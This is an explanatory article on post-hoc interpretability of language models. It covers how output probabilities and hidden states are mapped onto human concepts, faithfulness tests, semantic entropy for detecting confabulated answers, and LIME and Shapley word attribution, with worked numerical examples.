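# Post-hoc interpretability of language models: relating probabilities and hidden states to human concepts

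## What is mapped, and onto what

Post-hoc interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that translates what a trained language model computes into terms people use. A language model works with long lists of numbers and ends each step with a probability for every possible next piece of text. The people who build, use or regulate it ask different kinds of questions, such as whether a prediction depends on the loop in a program, whether the model's internal state differs between true and false statements, or whether anything inside it stands for France.

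Test scores are not enough to answer such questions. A model can produce correct code by relying on accidental patterns in the prompt, and *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2025) points out that this cannot be detected from accuracy scores alone. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) calls accountability perhaps the core motive for the field. When a model's mistake harms someone, somebody has to explain the mistake after the model has already been built.

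### From text to probabilities

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Token boundaries often don't match the units a person would see. Khati and colleagues give the example of the function name readFile(), which splits into "read", "File" and further pieces. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a row of numbers in a table learned during training.

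*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, as a residual stream, a running sum at each token position that starts with the embedding. Every layer adds to this sum twice. An attention block adds information from the same and earlier positions, and a feed-forward block then adds what it computes from the vector at that position alone. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

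Even a short prompt produces many of these vectors. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines *Gaperon*, a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. A ten-token prompt therefore gives 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million numbers. The model predicts the next token from the last position alone. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last can draw on the whole prompt.

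To turn that last vector into a prediction, the model multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The vector's dot product with a token's column is that token's logit, a score that can be any real number. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the final vector as the sum of the embedding and everything the attention and feed-forward blocks added. If we ignore the normalisation steps, each of those additions therefore contributes separately to each logit, and several interpretability methods depend on this.

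The softmax function turns the logits into an output distribution:

p_i = exp(z_i) / sum_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Each p_i lies between 0 and 1, and they sum to 1 (*Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures*, 2024). For example, if a vocabulary has four tokens, "Paris", "Lyon", "the" and "a", with logits 1.79, 0, 0.69 and 0, the exponentials are about 6, 1, 2 and 1. These sum to about 10, so the probabilities are about 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding 5 to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A single logit therefore cannot be converted to a probability without the others.

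To write a longer text, the software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. The probability of several tokens in a row is a product, by the chain rule of probability:

P(t_1, ..., t_n) = P(t_1) × P(t_2 | t_1) × ... × P(t_n | t_1, ..., t_(n-1))

If "New" has probability 0.3 and "York" has probability 0.5 after "New", then "New York" has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. No single entry in the first distribution gives the probability of the whole phrase.

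Not every recent model has a single running sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a residual stream made up of several parallel streams. Each layer takes in a weighted mixture of them and adds its result back to all of them, while another matrix blends the streams with one another. A "hidden state" is then a small stack of vectors, and anyone who reads only one stream is choosing which part of it to interpret. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, note that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not carry over directly. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams, set two streams to zero at a time and then restored one of the two. With streams 1 and 3 removed, restoring stream 3 undid on average 82 per cent of the disturbance to the output distribution, and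 restoring stream 1 undid 67 per cent, although the contents of the two looked fairly similar. These percentages come from a small research model and may not hold for DeepSeek's models.

### Numbers without labels

Developers train a language model to give high probability to the tokens that come next in a large body of text. This objective depends only on the probabilities the model outputs, so two sets of internal vectors that lead to the same probabilities score equally well, whether or not a person could make sense of either.

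Ferrando and colleagues give a neat demonstration with a small linear network, f(x) = xW_1W_2. Rotate the intermediate vector xW_1 by a matrix O, and undo the rotation just before the next step:

f(x) = xW_1 O O^(-1) W_2

The output is the same as before for every input, but nearly every number in the intermediate vector has changed. So position alone cannot make the 217th number in such a vector mean "France". The argument is weaker inside a feed-forward block, where the model passes each number separately through a non-linear function, so a rotation would change the output. The individual numbers there, which researchers call neurons, are more likely to mean something on their own.

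Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that a single neuron often responds to seemingly unrelated inputs. They attribute this to superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of many neurons.

The output probabilities also have to be mapped onto concepts, even though they look easier to interpret because each one comes with a token. The softmax assigns a probability to every string in the vocabulary, but it has no entry for the concept of a city. The token "Paris" can be a city or a girl's name. "New" may be the start of "New York", "New Delhi" or "New shoes". The word "the" may lead on to "the capital", which refers to a city without naming it.

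### Post-hoc, local, global

Madsen and colleagues use "post-hoc" for methods that produce an explanation after the model is trained, and "intrinsic" for models whose design is supposed to provide the explanation. Post-hoc methods have the practical advantage of not affecting the model's performance. Critics object that there may be no explanation to find in a model that was not designed to provide one, and that the methods then produce false explanations. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same testing as any other. Their example is attention weights, which many people treated as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that view.

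A local explanation concerns the model's behaviour on one input. Most early work was local. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) counted 46 local explanations among 50 papers, although it had looked for papers that justify predictions, which biases the count towards them. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general, but some definitions are much stricter than others. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) requires that a person be able to follow the entire reasoning that leads to every possible outcome, a standard that a small decision tree meets but no large language model does. Madsen and colleagues require only a summary of some specific aspect of the model, and in practice even this is usually a statement about behaviour over many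 inputs.

Feldhus and Kopf define a concept as a description, in terms a person can understand, of a pattern or property that a model has learned to represent. The pattern can be superficial, such as words starting with "anti-", grammatical, such as direct objects, or semantic, such as names of capital cities. A category that people recognise, such as cities, meets this definition only if the model has learned to represent it as a group, and researchers are often investigating whether it has.

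### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two properties that earlier authors had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses essentially the same definitions for today's large models.

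An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg show how badly this can mislead with a hypothetical system that highlights "important" words in the input. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, and they make better decisions as a result. The system would do well in a user study, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its answers. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be part of a test of its faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

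This matters more for concepts than for most kinds of explanation. "The model relied on the conditional statement" is easy to believe, whether or not it is true, because a programmer would put it that way. Madsen and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which more abstract forms of explanation are typically easier to understand but may reflect less of what the model does.

### Three steps from an input to a general statement

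Methods that differ greatly in their machinery have a common outline. Let x be one input, such as a prompt. The researcher reads something from the model on that input, s(x), which may be the output distribution, a set of scores for the input tokens, or a hidden state. A mapping function m turns the reading into a statement about concepts, m(s(x)). That is a local explanation. An aggregation rule then combines the local explanations into a global one:

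G = aggregate over x of m(s(x))

Khati and colleagues use nearly this form to describe their method for models that write code. They find the input tokens that suffice for a prediction, map these onto programming categories, and summarize the results over many samples with a function g, such as an average or a maximum.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how much the outcome depends on who sets up the three steps. The reading s(x) is the output distribution. The mapping m sums the probabilities of all tokens on a list of city names. The aggregation rule is the mean over three prompts.

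| Prompt | Output distribution | Probability of "city" |
|---|---|---|
| The train to Marseille leaves from | Paris 0.6, Lyon 0.1, the 0.2, a 0.1 | 0.7 |
| He has an office in | London 0.4, Paris 0.2, the 0.3, a 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Her daughter's name is | Emma 0.5, Anna 0.3, Paris 0.2 | 0.2 |

The mean is 0.5, but "Paris" in the third prompt refers to a girl. A mapping that took the context into account would give 0 there, lowering the mean to 0.43. For the prompt about the train, 0.7 understates how often the finished sentence would name a city, since "the" might continue as "the main station in Paris". Leaving out the third prompt raises the mean to 0.65, and using only railway timetables as prompts would push it close to 1. The median of the three values is 0.6 and the maximum is 0.7. A researcher who counted the prompts where "city" exceeds one half would report two out of three.

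The right choice depends on the question. A mean suits a question about average behaviour, and a maximum suits a question about whether something ever happens. The statement "the model assigns 0.5 to cities" can mislead readers if it is given without the list of cities, the prompts and the rule that produced the number.

Each step also loses information. Seven cities at 0.1 each would also give 0.7, so the mapping discards how the probability was spread, which entropy measures. The mean would still be 0.5 if all three prompts had scored 0.5. Khati and colleagues acknowledge a similar loss in their mapping, which discards the order of the tokens.

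The toy result is also limited in a more basic way because it describes only the model's outputs. It would be the same whether or not any hidden state stood for "city", so it cannot support a claim that the model represents cities as a group. To support that claim, a researcher would have to read hidden states and change them.

### Concepts that people bring and concepts that they find

The list of cities existed before anyone ran the model. Researchers often start this way, with syntactic categories, labelled topics, or true and false statements, and then check whether the model's probabilities or hidden states correspond to them. For instance, they may test whether some direction in the space of hidden states separates true statements from false ones. This approach gives them labelled examples to check against, but Feldhus and Kopf point out that a fixed set of concepts can miss things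 the model has learned that nobody thought to include.

The alternative is to look for structure in the model and name it afterwards. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) presents CoCoA, which clusters the hidden states of code tokens without hand-made categories. Researchers also take this approach with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a model's hidden states from a few active directions at a time. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that this training rewards only accurate rebuilding. Readable directions are a by-product, and a person or another model names them later by identifying what the inputs that most activate each direction have in common.

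A label can fit the examples and still be wrong. If a direction is active on "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille", the label "city" fits, but so does "French proper noun". Telling the two apart requires texts that mention other cities or other French names. Šekrst and Geld warn that such a label may capture something merely correlated with what the direction does, and may then fail when the data change. Finding concepts in the model also still depends on human choices of texts, clustering method and namer. Feldhus and Kopf add that descriptions are limited to the concepts in the underlying data.

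### What to ask of a result

To assess a claim such as "the model uses concept C", a reader needs to know who chose C, what the mapping discarded, which inputs the claim covers, and what test could disprove it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an interpretation approximates the model's process, so by definition it loses information and must differ from that process on some inputs. They expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful interpretation, and they would prefer that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or for one region of the input space but not for neighbouring ones. On this view, a claim that an interpretation is faithful should specify the range of inputs it covers.

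The last question is the hardest because nobody can observe a model's "reasoning" directly and compare it with the explanation. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so their results on faithfulness can vary with the task and the model. One common proxy, erasure, deletes the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the prediction changes, or keeps only those parts and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Another, which Luo and colleagues list under stability, checks that similar inputs receive similar explanations.

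Under a third proxy, a method scores worse if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. This assumes that identical predictions imply identical reasoning, which is hard to accept, because two programs can sort a list with quite different algorithms and return the same result.

Changing the model's internal state gives a more direct test. Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The proposed explanation was that an internal feature for Texas became active as an intermediate step toward the answer, "Austin". When the experimenters replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". That answer would have been very unlikely if the Texas explanation were wrong. But the features came from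 a substitute network that the experimenters had trained to imitate the model, so the test doesn't prove that the explanation describes the model itself.

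## Grouping possible answers by meaning: semantic entropy

A language model's output distribution ranks strings, but people usually want to know which answer is most probable under the model, whatever the wording. The most likely string may not give the most likely answer, because an answer's probability can be split across several wordings. Suppose a model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.4, "Paris" 0.35 and "It is Paris" 0.25. "Rome" is the most likely string, even though the answer Paris has a total probability of 0.6.

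### Competition between wordings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Their main example is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is also correct but is not an option. This can leave "whirlpool bath" with less probability than the wrong option "puddle". In another example, GPT-3 correctly preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but switched to "Canada" when "U.S. of A." replaced "USA" as the first option.

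Their remedy divides out how common a wording is in the first place:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt is a short stub such as "the answer is:". A rare wording has a low probability after both prompts, so its rarity roughly cancels out. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, from 61.0 to 66.7 per cent, but lowered accuracy on ARC Easy, which tests school science, from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent.

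Holtzman and colleagues also tried to remove the competition. They reversed questions about cause and effect so that the model scored the same sentence after each option, which leaves no rival wordings. If competition had made plain probability scoring less accurate, that scoring should have improved on the reversed questions, but it improved for only four of the eight models. The reversed sentences were sometimes less natural, which may have hidden part of the effect, but the result gives limited support to their conclusion that competition is the primary cause.

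Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition between synonyms could change a model's answer. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, all other strings together have 0.1. Even if they were all synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still be the model's choice. When the researchers listed the options in the prompt and added two solved examples, competition could have changed the answers of instruction-tuned models in at most 5 per cent of cases. For some models without such tuning, moving probability onto the listed options lowered accuracy, so competition cannot be the only reason models pick wrong options.

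### Fixed lists of words

The simplest way to pool wordings is a verbalizer, a fixed list that assigns words in the vocabulary to class labels. For instance, to classify a film review, a researcher can add "The film was" and a blank, then read the probabilities of words that might fill the blank. *AdaPrompt* (2022) starts with "good" for positive and "bad" for negative, and finds more words using a second model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. It scores each class by the average probability of its words.

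Summing and averaging can rank classes differently. If "good" has probability 0.3, "great" 0.1 and "bad" 0.25, the positive words have the larger sum (0.4 against 0.25) but the smaller average (0.2 against 0.25). Averaging prevents a class from scoring higher merely because its list is longer, but the average, unlike the sum, is not the probability that the model will use one of the listed words.

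Choosing the words by hand is laborious, and *Label-Aware Automatic Verbalizer for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2023) notes that they may not be the best words for a given model. One automatic alternative collects words with similar embeddings, but it ignores the input text and can misplace words with several meanings. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, proposes a stricter method related to the verbalizer for professional uses such as diagnosis. The researcher specifies in advance how words map to meaningful states, in a form that others can test.

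A verbalizer works when there are a few known classes. For an open question such as "What does this protein do?", nobody can list every wording of every possible answer beforehand.

### From sampled answers to an entropy

In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) avoid the list by letting the model answer and then grouping its answers by meaning. They call the resulting measure semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) refined it and tested it more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

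The software first runs the model on the same question several times, usually ten in the 2024 experiments, changing only the random seed used to sample tokens.

The method then puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that whenever one is true, the other must be true too. The comparison includes the question, because "Paris" only states something as an answer to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" A second model judges entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a fairly small model that other researchers had trained on sentence pairs labelled for entailment. Farquhar and colleagues later used GPT-3.5 for most of their experiments. To save time, the software compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group.

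Next it adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group c, for a question x:

p(c|x) = sum over strings s in c of p(s|x)

A sample never contains every possible string, so the 2024 version divides each group's total by the sum over all groups. It also averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of adding them, so that long answers don't look improbable simply because they have more tokens. The 2024 paper acknowledges that this averaging has little theoretical justification.

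Finally, the software computes the entropy of the groups:

H = -sum_c p(c|x) log2 p(c|x)

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. Both papers use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. The entropy is 0 if all the probability falls on one meaning, and 1 bit if it is split equally between two.

Take the answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It is Paris" with 0.3 and "Rome" with 0.2. Over strings, the entropy is

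0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits

The first two answers mean the same, so the groups have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy over meanings is

0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits

The 2023 paper estimated the entropy by averaging -log p(c|x) over the groups with equal weight, which would give 1.32 bits in this example. The 2024 version weights each group by its probability, which gives 0.72 bits.

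A variant called discrete semantic entropy needs only the sampled texts. It replaces p(c|x) with the share of samples in each group. If ten samples contain "Paris" five times, "It is Paris" three times and "Rome" twice, the shares are again 0.8 and 0.2. Outsiders can therefore use it on a commercial model whose probabilities are not available to them. Farquhar and colleagues report that it performed about as well as the full version.

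### Any grouping lowers entropy

The fall from 1.49 to 0.72 bits says nothing about whether the groups are sensible. Let S be the string and C its group. Since the string determines the group,

H(S) = H(S, C) = H(C) + H(S | C)

and H(S | C) ≥ 0, so H(C) ≤ H(S).

The term H(S | C) is the uncertainty about wording that remains once the meaning is known, about three quarters of a bit in the example. Nothing in the proof requires the groups to have anything to do with meaning:

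| How the three answers are grouped | Group probabilities | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Each string separately | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.49 |
| "It is Paris" with "Rome" | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 |
| By number of words | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.88 |
| By meaning | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.72 |
| All together | 1 | 0 |

Grouping by meaning looks better here than grouping by number of words only because of the numbers chosen. If "It is Paris" had probability 0.2 and "Rome" had 0.3, the two results would be swapped. A drop in entropy is therefore no evidence that a set of categories is meaningful, including syntactic categories for code. Showing that requires an independent test, such as whether entropy over groups predicts mistakes better than entropy over strings.

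### Does it predict mistakes?

Both papers report the results of this test as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters on about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and CoQA contains questions about a passage that the model can read. On TriviaQA, ten answers from the largest model fell into 3.89 groups on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the groups without using their probabilities gave 0.79 and 0.66, so the probabilities added only a little predictive power on TriviaQA.

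The 2024 experiments tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct families. Each model answered 400 questions from each of five datasets, on trivia, Wikipedia passages, biomedicine, Google searches and school arithmetic. The researchers withheld the supporting passages because the models made too few mistakes when given them. GPT-4 decided whether each answer matched the reference.

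| Method | Mean AUROC over 30 model-dataset pairs |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

P(True) shows the model a set of its own sampled answers and measures how likely the model is to call a proposed answer true. It seemed to improve with model size, and the authors expect it to become more competitive for very capable models. Embedding regression trains a classifier on the model's last hidden state to predict whether its answer is right, so it needs questions with known answers. It got worse when the training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Comparing semantic entropy with string entropy is the most relevant test of the grouping itself, and the gap of about 0.1 is good evidence that the groups capture something useful.

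A paragraph makes many claims, so longer texts have to be split into claims that are scored separately. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over the six questions. This score separated true from false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The researchers identify writing suitable questions as the main source of errors.

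### When the judge groups answers wrongly

The measure depends on the model that decides which answers mean the same. By the proof above, wrongly merging groups can only lower the entropy, which hides uncertainty, while wrongly splitting a group can only raise it. In one of the 2024 failures, the answering model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the software split the answers into separate groups and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

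Kuhn and colleagues checked their judge against 300 hand-labelled answers and found it correct for 92.7 per cent on TriviaQA and 95.5 per cent on CoQA. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) reports a much less favourable result for pairs of correct answers that differ in length, such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris". Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29, where 1 means that two answers have the same meaning.

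They then trained a replacement, an encoder trained to place two right answers to a question close together and a wrong answer further away. The training data consisted of answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B and marked right or wrong by another model. With this encoder as the judge and the entropy calculation unchanged, the mean AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of models and datasets, half of them with questions about images. On WebQuestions, it rose from 0.488, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.719.

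This is strong evidence that the judge matters, although the starting score of 0.610 is not directly comparable with the 2024 score of 0.790, which was measured on different models with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The new judge also lacks one advantage of the original method, because training it requires questions with known answers. Hoche and colleagues trained it on a dataset they did not use in any of their tests, so it did at least work on unfamiliar questions.

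For short answers, string matching can do better than an entailment judge. *Anchor and Check* (2026) compared the two on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. Switching from matching to a small entailment model lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method based on agreement, and an audit of 200 merged pairs found that 8 per cent were clearly wrong. The paper limits this finding to the judge it tested.

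Larger models may group answers more accurately. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language models grouped short factual answers with about 94 per cent accuracy, and most of their errors came from splitting long-winded refusals into separate groups. But *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found weaker results when it compared groupings by a language model and by embeddings with those of a human rater. Both methods scored between 0.60 and 0.88 on several measures where 1 means perfect agreement.

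### Uncertain is not the same as wrong

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may answer correctly on one run and name a different variant of the protein on the next. Semantic entropy can detect this arbitrariness, but Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly that it can't detect a mistake the model makes every time.

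*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) gives an example in which semantic entropy was 0 even though the model was wrong. Asked "What is a third divided by a half?", the model repeatedly computed 3 divided by 0.5 and answered 6. The right answer is two thirds.

Such cases are common on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an AUROC of only 0.58 there for semantic entropy, against 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers trained on hidden states. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones, but both averages were close to zero. The experiment used five samples at a temperature of 0.7, and semantic entropy depends on these sampling settings as well as on the model. Lowering the temperature concentrates the draws on the most likely tokens. *HACK* (2025) found more mistakes that looked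 certain at 0.5 than at 1, but Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at 0.5.

One response is to compare a model's answers with those of other models. Hamidieh et al. (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. When a model's own samples agreed with each other, its wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than its right ones did. This comparison can expose errors specific to one model, but probably not a misconception that all the models learned from similar texts.

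Semantic entropy can also be high when the model makes no mistake. For example, "Name a city in France" has many right answers, and a model that gives different ones across samples will have high entropy.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the model's answers to a single question differ in meaning, but it does not explain why they differ. In the example with 0.72 bits, the score would be the same whether "Rome" came from confusion between two countries, an error in the training data or something else. Like the toy score for cities, it describes only the model's outputs, not its hidden states.

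### Fewer samples, or none

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and grouping them can take up to 45 pairwise comparisons. Ten samples can also miss some meanings. A meaning with probability 0.05 has about a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in any of them. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reports that both the full and discrete versions underestimate semantic entropy, and that estimating the number of unseen meanings corrects this. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also allows for answers that could have appeared but did not.

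More samples don't always help. In *Anchor and Check*, ten samples did no better than five on three of the models. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate to reach the same performance with 41 per cent fewer samples on average.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a hidden state whether semantic entropy is high or low. The training labels come from computing semantic entropy in the usual way, by sampling answers to a set of questions. After training, the probe needs only a single run of the model for each new question, with no sampling. It also works on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has produced any of its answer, so that state already contains some information about how much the answers will vary.

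*SEReDeEP* (2025) reports that using the probe loses about 10 per cent of precision. The probe also returns only a score, without the competing answers that a person could inspect. Probes trained directly on right and wrong answers predicted mistakes better on familiar tasks, but semantic entropy probes did better on tasks absent from the training data.

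## From one prediction to many: LIME and the combining of local explanations

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, but not which part of the prompt is responsible. Attribution methods try to find this by changing the input and recording how the output changes. One of the best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME needs no access to a model's internal workings. They tested it mainly on classifiers, which sort inputs into a few classes.

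### Scoring the words of one text

Suppose a classifier gives a film review some probability of being positive. LIME makes thousands of copies of the review, deletes random words from each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear model g that predicts the classifier's probability from which words are present:

g(z') = w_0 + sum_j w_j z'_j

Here z'_j is 1 if copy z still contains word j and 0 if it doesn't. The fit minimizes a weighted squared error:

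sum over z of exp(-D(x, z)^2 / σ^2) × (f(z) - g(z'))^2

f(z) is the classifier's probability for the copy, and D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original review x. Copies with few deletions therefore count more, and σ sets how quickly the others lose influence. To keep the explanation short, the software first picks K words using Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and then refits the weights for those words alone. A large positive weight means that the word pushed the probability up.

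Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94 per cent of held-out posts, but LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class.

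A linear model has trouble when the effect of one word depends on another. Take an invented classifier and the two-word review "not good":

| Words left in the text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| not good | 0.1 |
| good | 0.9 |
| not | 0.3 |
| (none) | 0.5 |

If all four versions count equally, the best fit gives "not" a weight of -0.5 and "good" a weight of +0.1. It then predicts 0.25 for the full review, but the classifier gives 0.1. If σ is so small that the empty text hardly counts, the weights become -0.8 and -0.2. So the sign of the weight for "good" depends on σ, a setting of the explanation method, even though the classifier is the same.

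Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have no faithful linear explanation if it is highly non-linear even close to the input. They also tested faithfulness directly on logistic regressions and decision trees that relied on at most ten words per text. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words on average. This is a good result, but these classifiers are far simpler than a language model.

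The other common source of word scores is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a payoff among players who earned it together. The players here are words and the payoff v is the model's output. As Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) explain in *llmSHAP*, a word's score is the average change in v when the word joins the others:

φ_i = sum over S of [|S|! (n - |S| - 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) - v(S)]

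The sum runs over every subset S of the n words that excludes word i. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which the words before i are exactly those in S. In the example, "good" raises the probability by 0.4 when added to the empty text and lowers it by 0.2 when added to "not", so its score is +0.1. The score of "not" is -0.5.

These two scores sum to -0.4, the difference between the full text (0.1) and the empty one (0.5). Shapley values always have this property, called efficiency. Deleting one word at a time from the full text gives -0.8 and -0.2, which sum to -1 instead. The equal-weight LIME fit matches the Shapley values here only because there are two words, and with longer texts the two methods generally differ. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) describes how Lundberg and Lee combined the two methods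 in SHAP, an additive model, like LIME's, whose weights keep the Shapley properties. A text of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so in practice software has to estimate the scores from a sample.

### Choosing a few texts to show

An explanation of one review may not hold for the next, and nobody has time to read thousands of them. The solution in the LIME paper, submodular pick, selects a few texts and shows a person their explanations. It arranges the LIME weights in a matrix W with one row per text and one column per word, where W_ij is the absolute weight of word j in text i. Each word then gets an importance:

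I_j = sqrt(sum_i |W_ij|)

A set of texts V gets a coverage score, which is the total importance of all the words that have a weight in at least one of the texts:

c(V) = sum of I_j over all j with W_ij > 0 for some i in V

The goal is to find the set of at most B texts with the highest coverage, where B is the number of explanations a person is willing to read. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large collection. The software instead adds one text at a time, always choosing the one that raises coverage most.

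For example, suppose review A has weights of 0.5 on "broken" and 0.36 on "refund", review B has 0.5 on "broken", and review C has 0.64 on "great". The importances are 1 for "broken", 0.6 for "refund" and 0.8 for "great". The software picks A first, with a coverage of 1.6. It then picks C, which adds 0.8, because B would add nothing.

Coverage is submodular, meaning that the amount a text adds never increases as the set grows. For such functions, greedy selection reaches at least 1 - 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible score. This guarantee applies only to the coverage of words, so the chosen texts may not represent the model's behaviour. For instance, a word counts as fully covered even if its weight is tiny.

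### Experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether explanations help people choose between two classifiers. They used the newsgroup classifier and a second version trained with many of the misleading words removed. The original was more accurate on newsgroup posts (94.0 per cent against 88.6) but much less accurate on 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects (57.3 per cent against 69.0). In each condition, 100 people recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, saw six-word explanations for six posts and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. They chose correctly more often when submodular pick had selected the posts than when the posts were selected at random. They also did better with LIME's explanations than with those from a simpler method that deletes influential words until the prediction changes.

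In another experiment, people marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without them. Ten people took part in the first round, five more worked on each resulting classifier in the second, and a third round brought the total to 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and it rose more with submodular pick than with random selection. Each chain of three people needed just under 11 minutes, and removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random selection.

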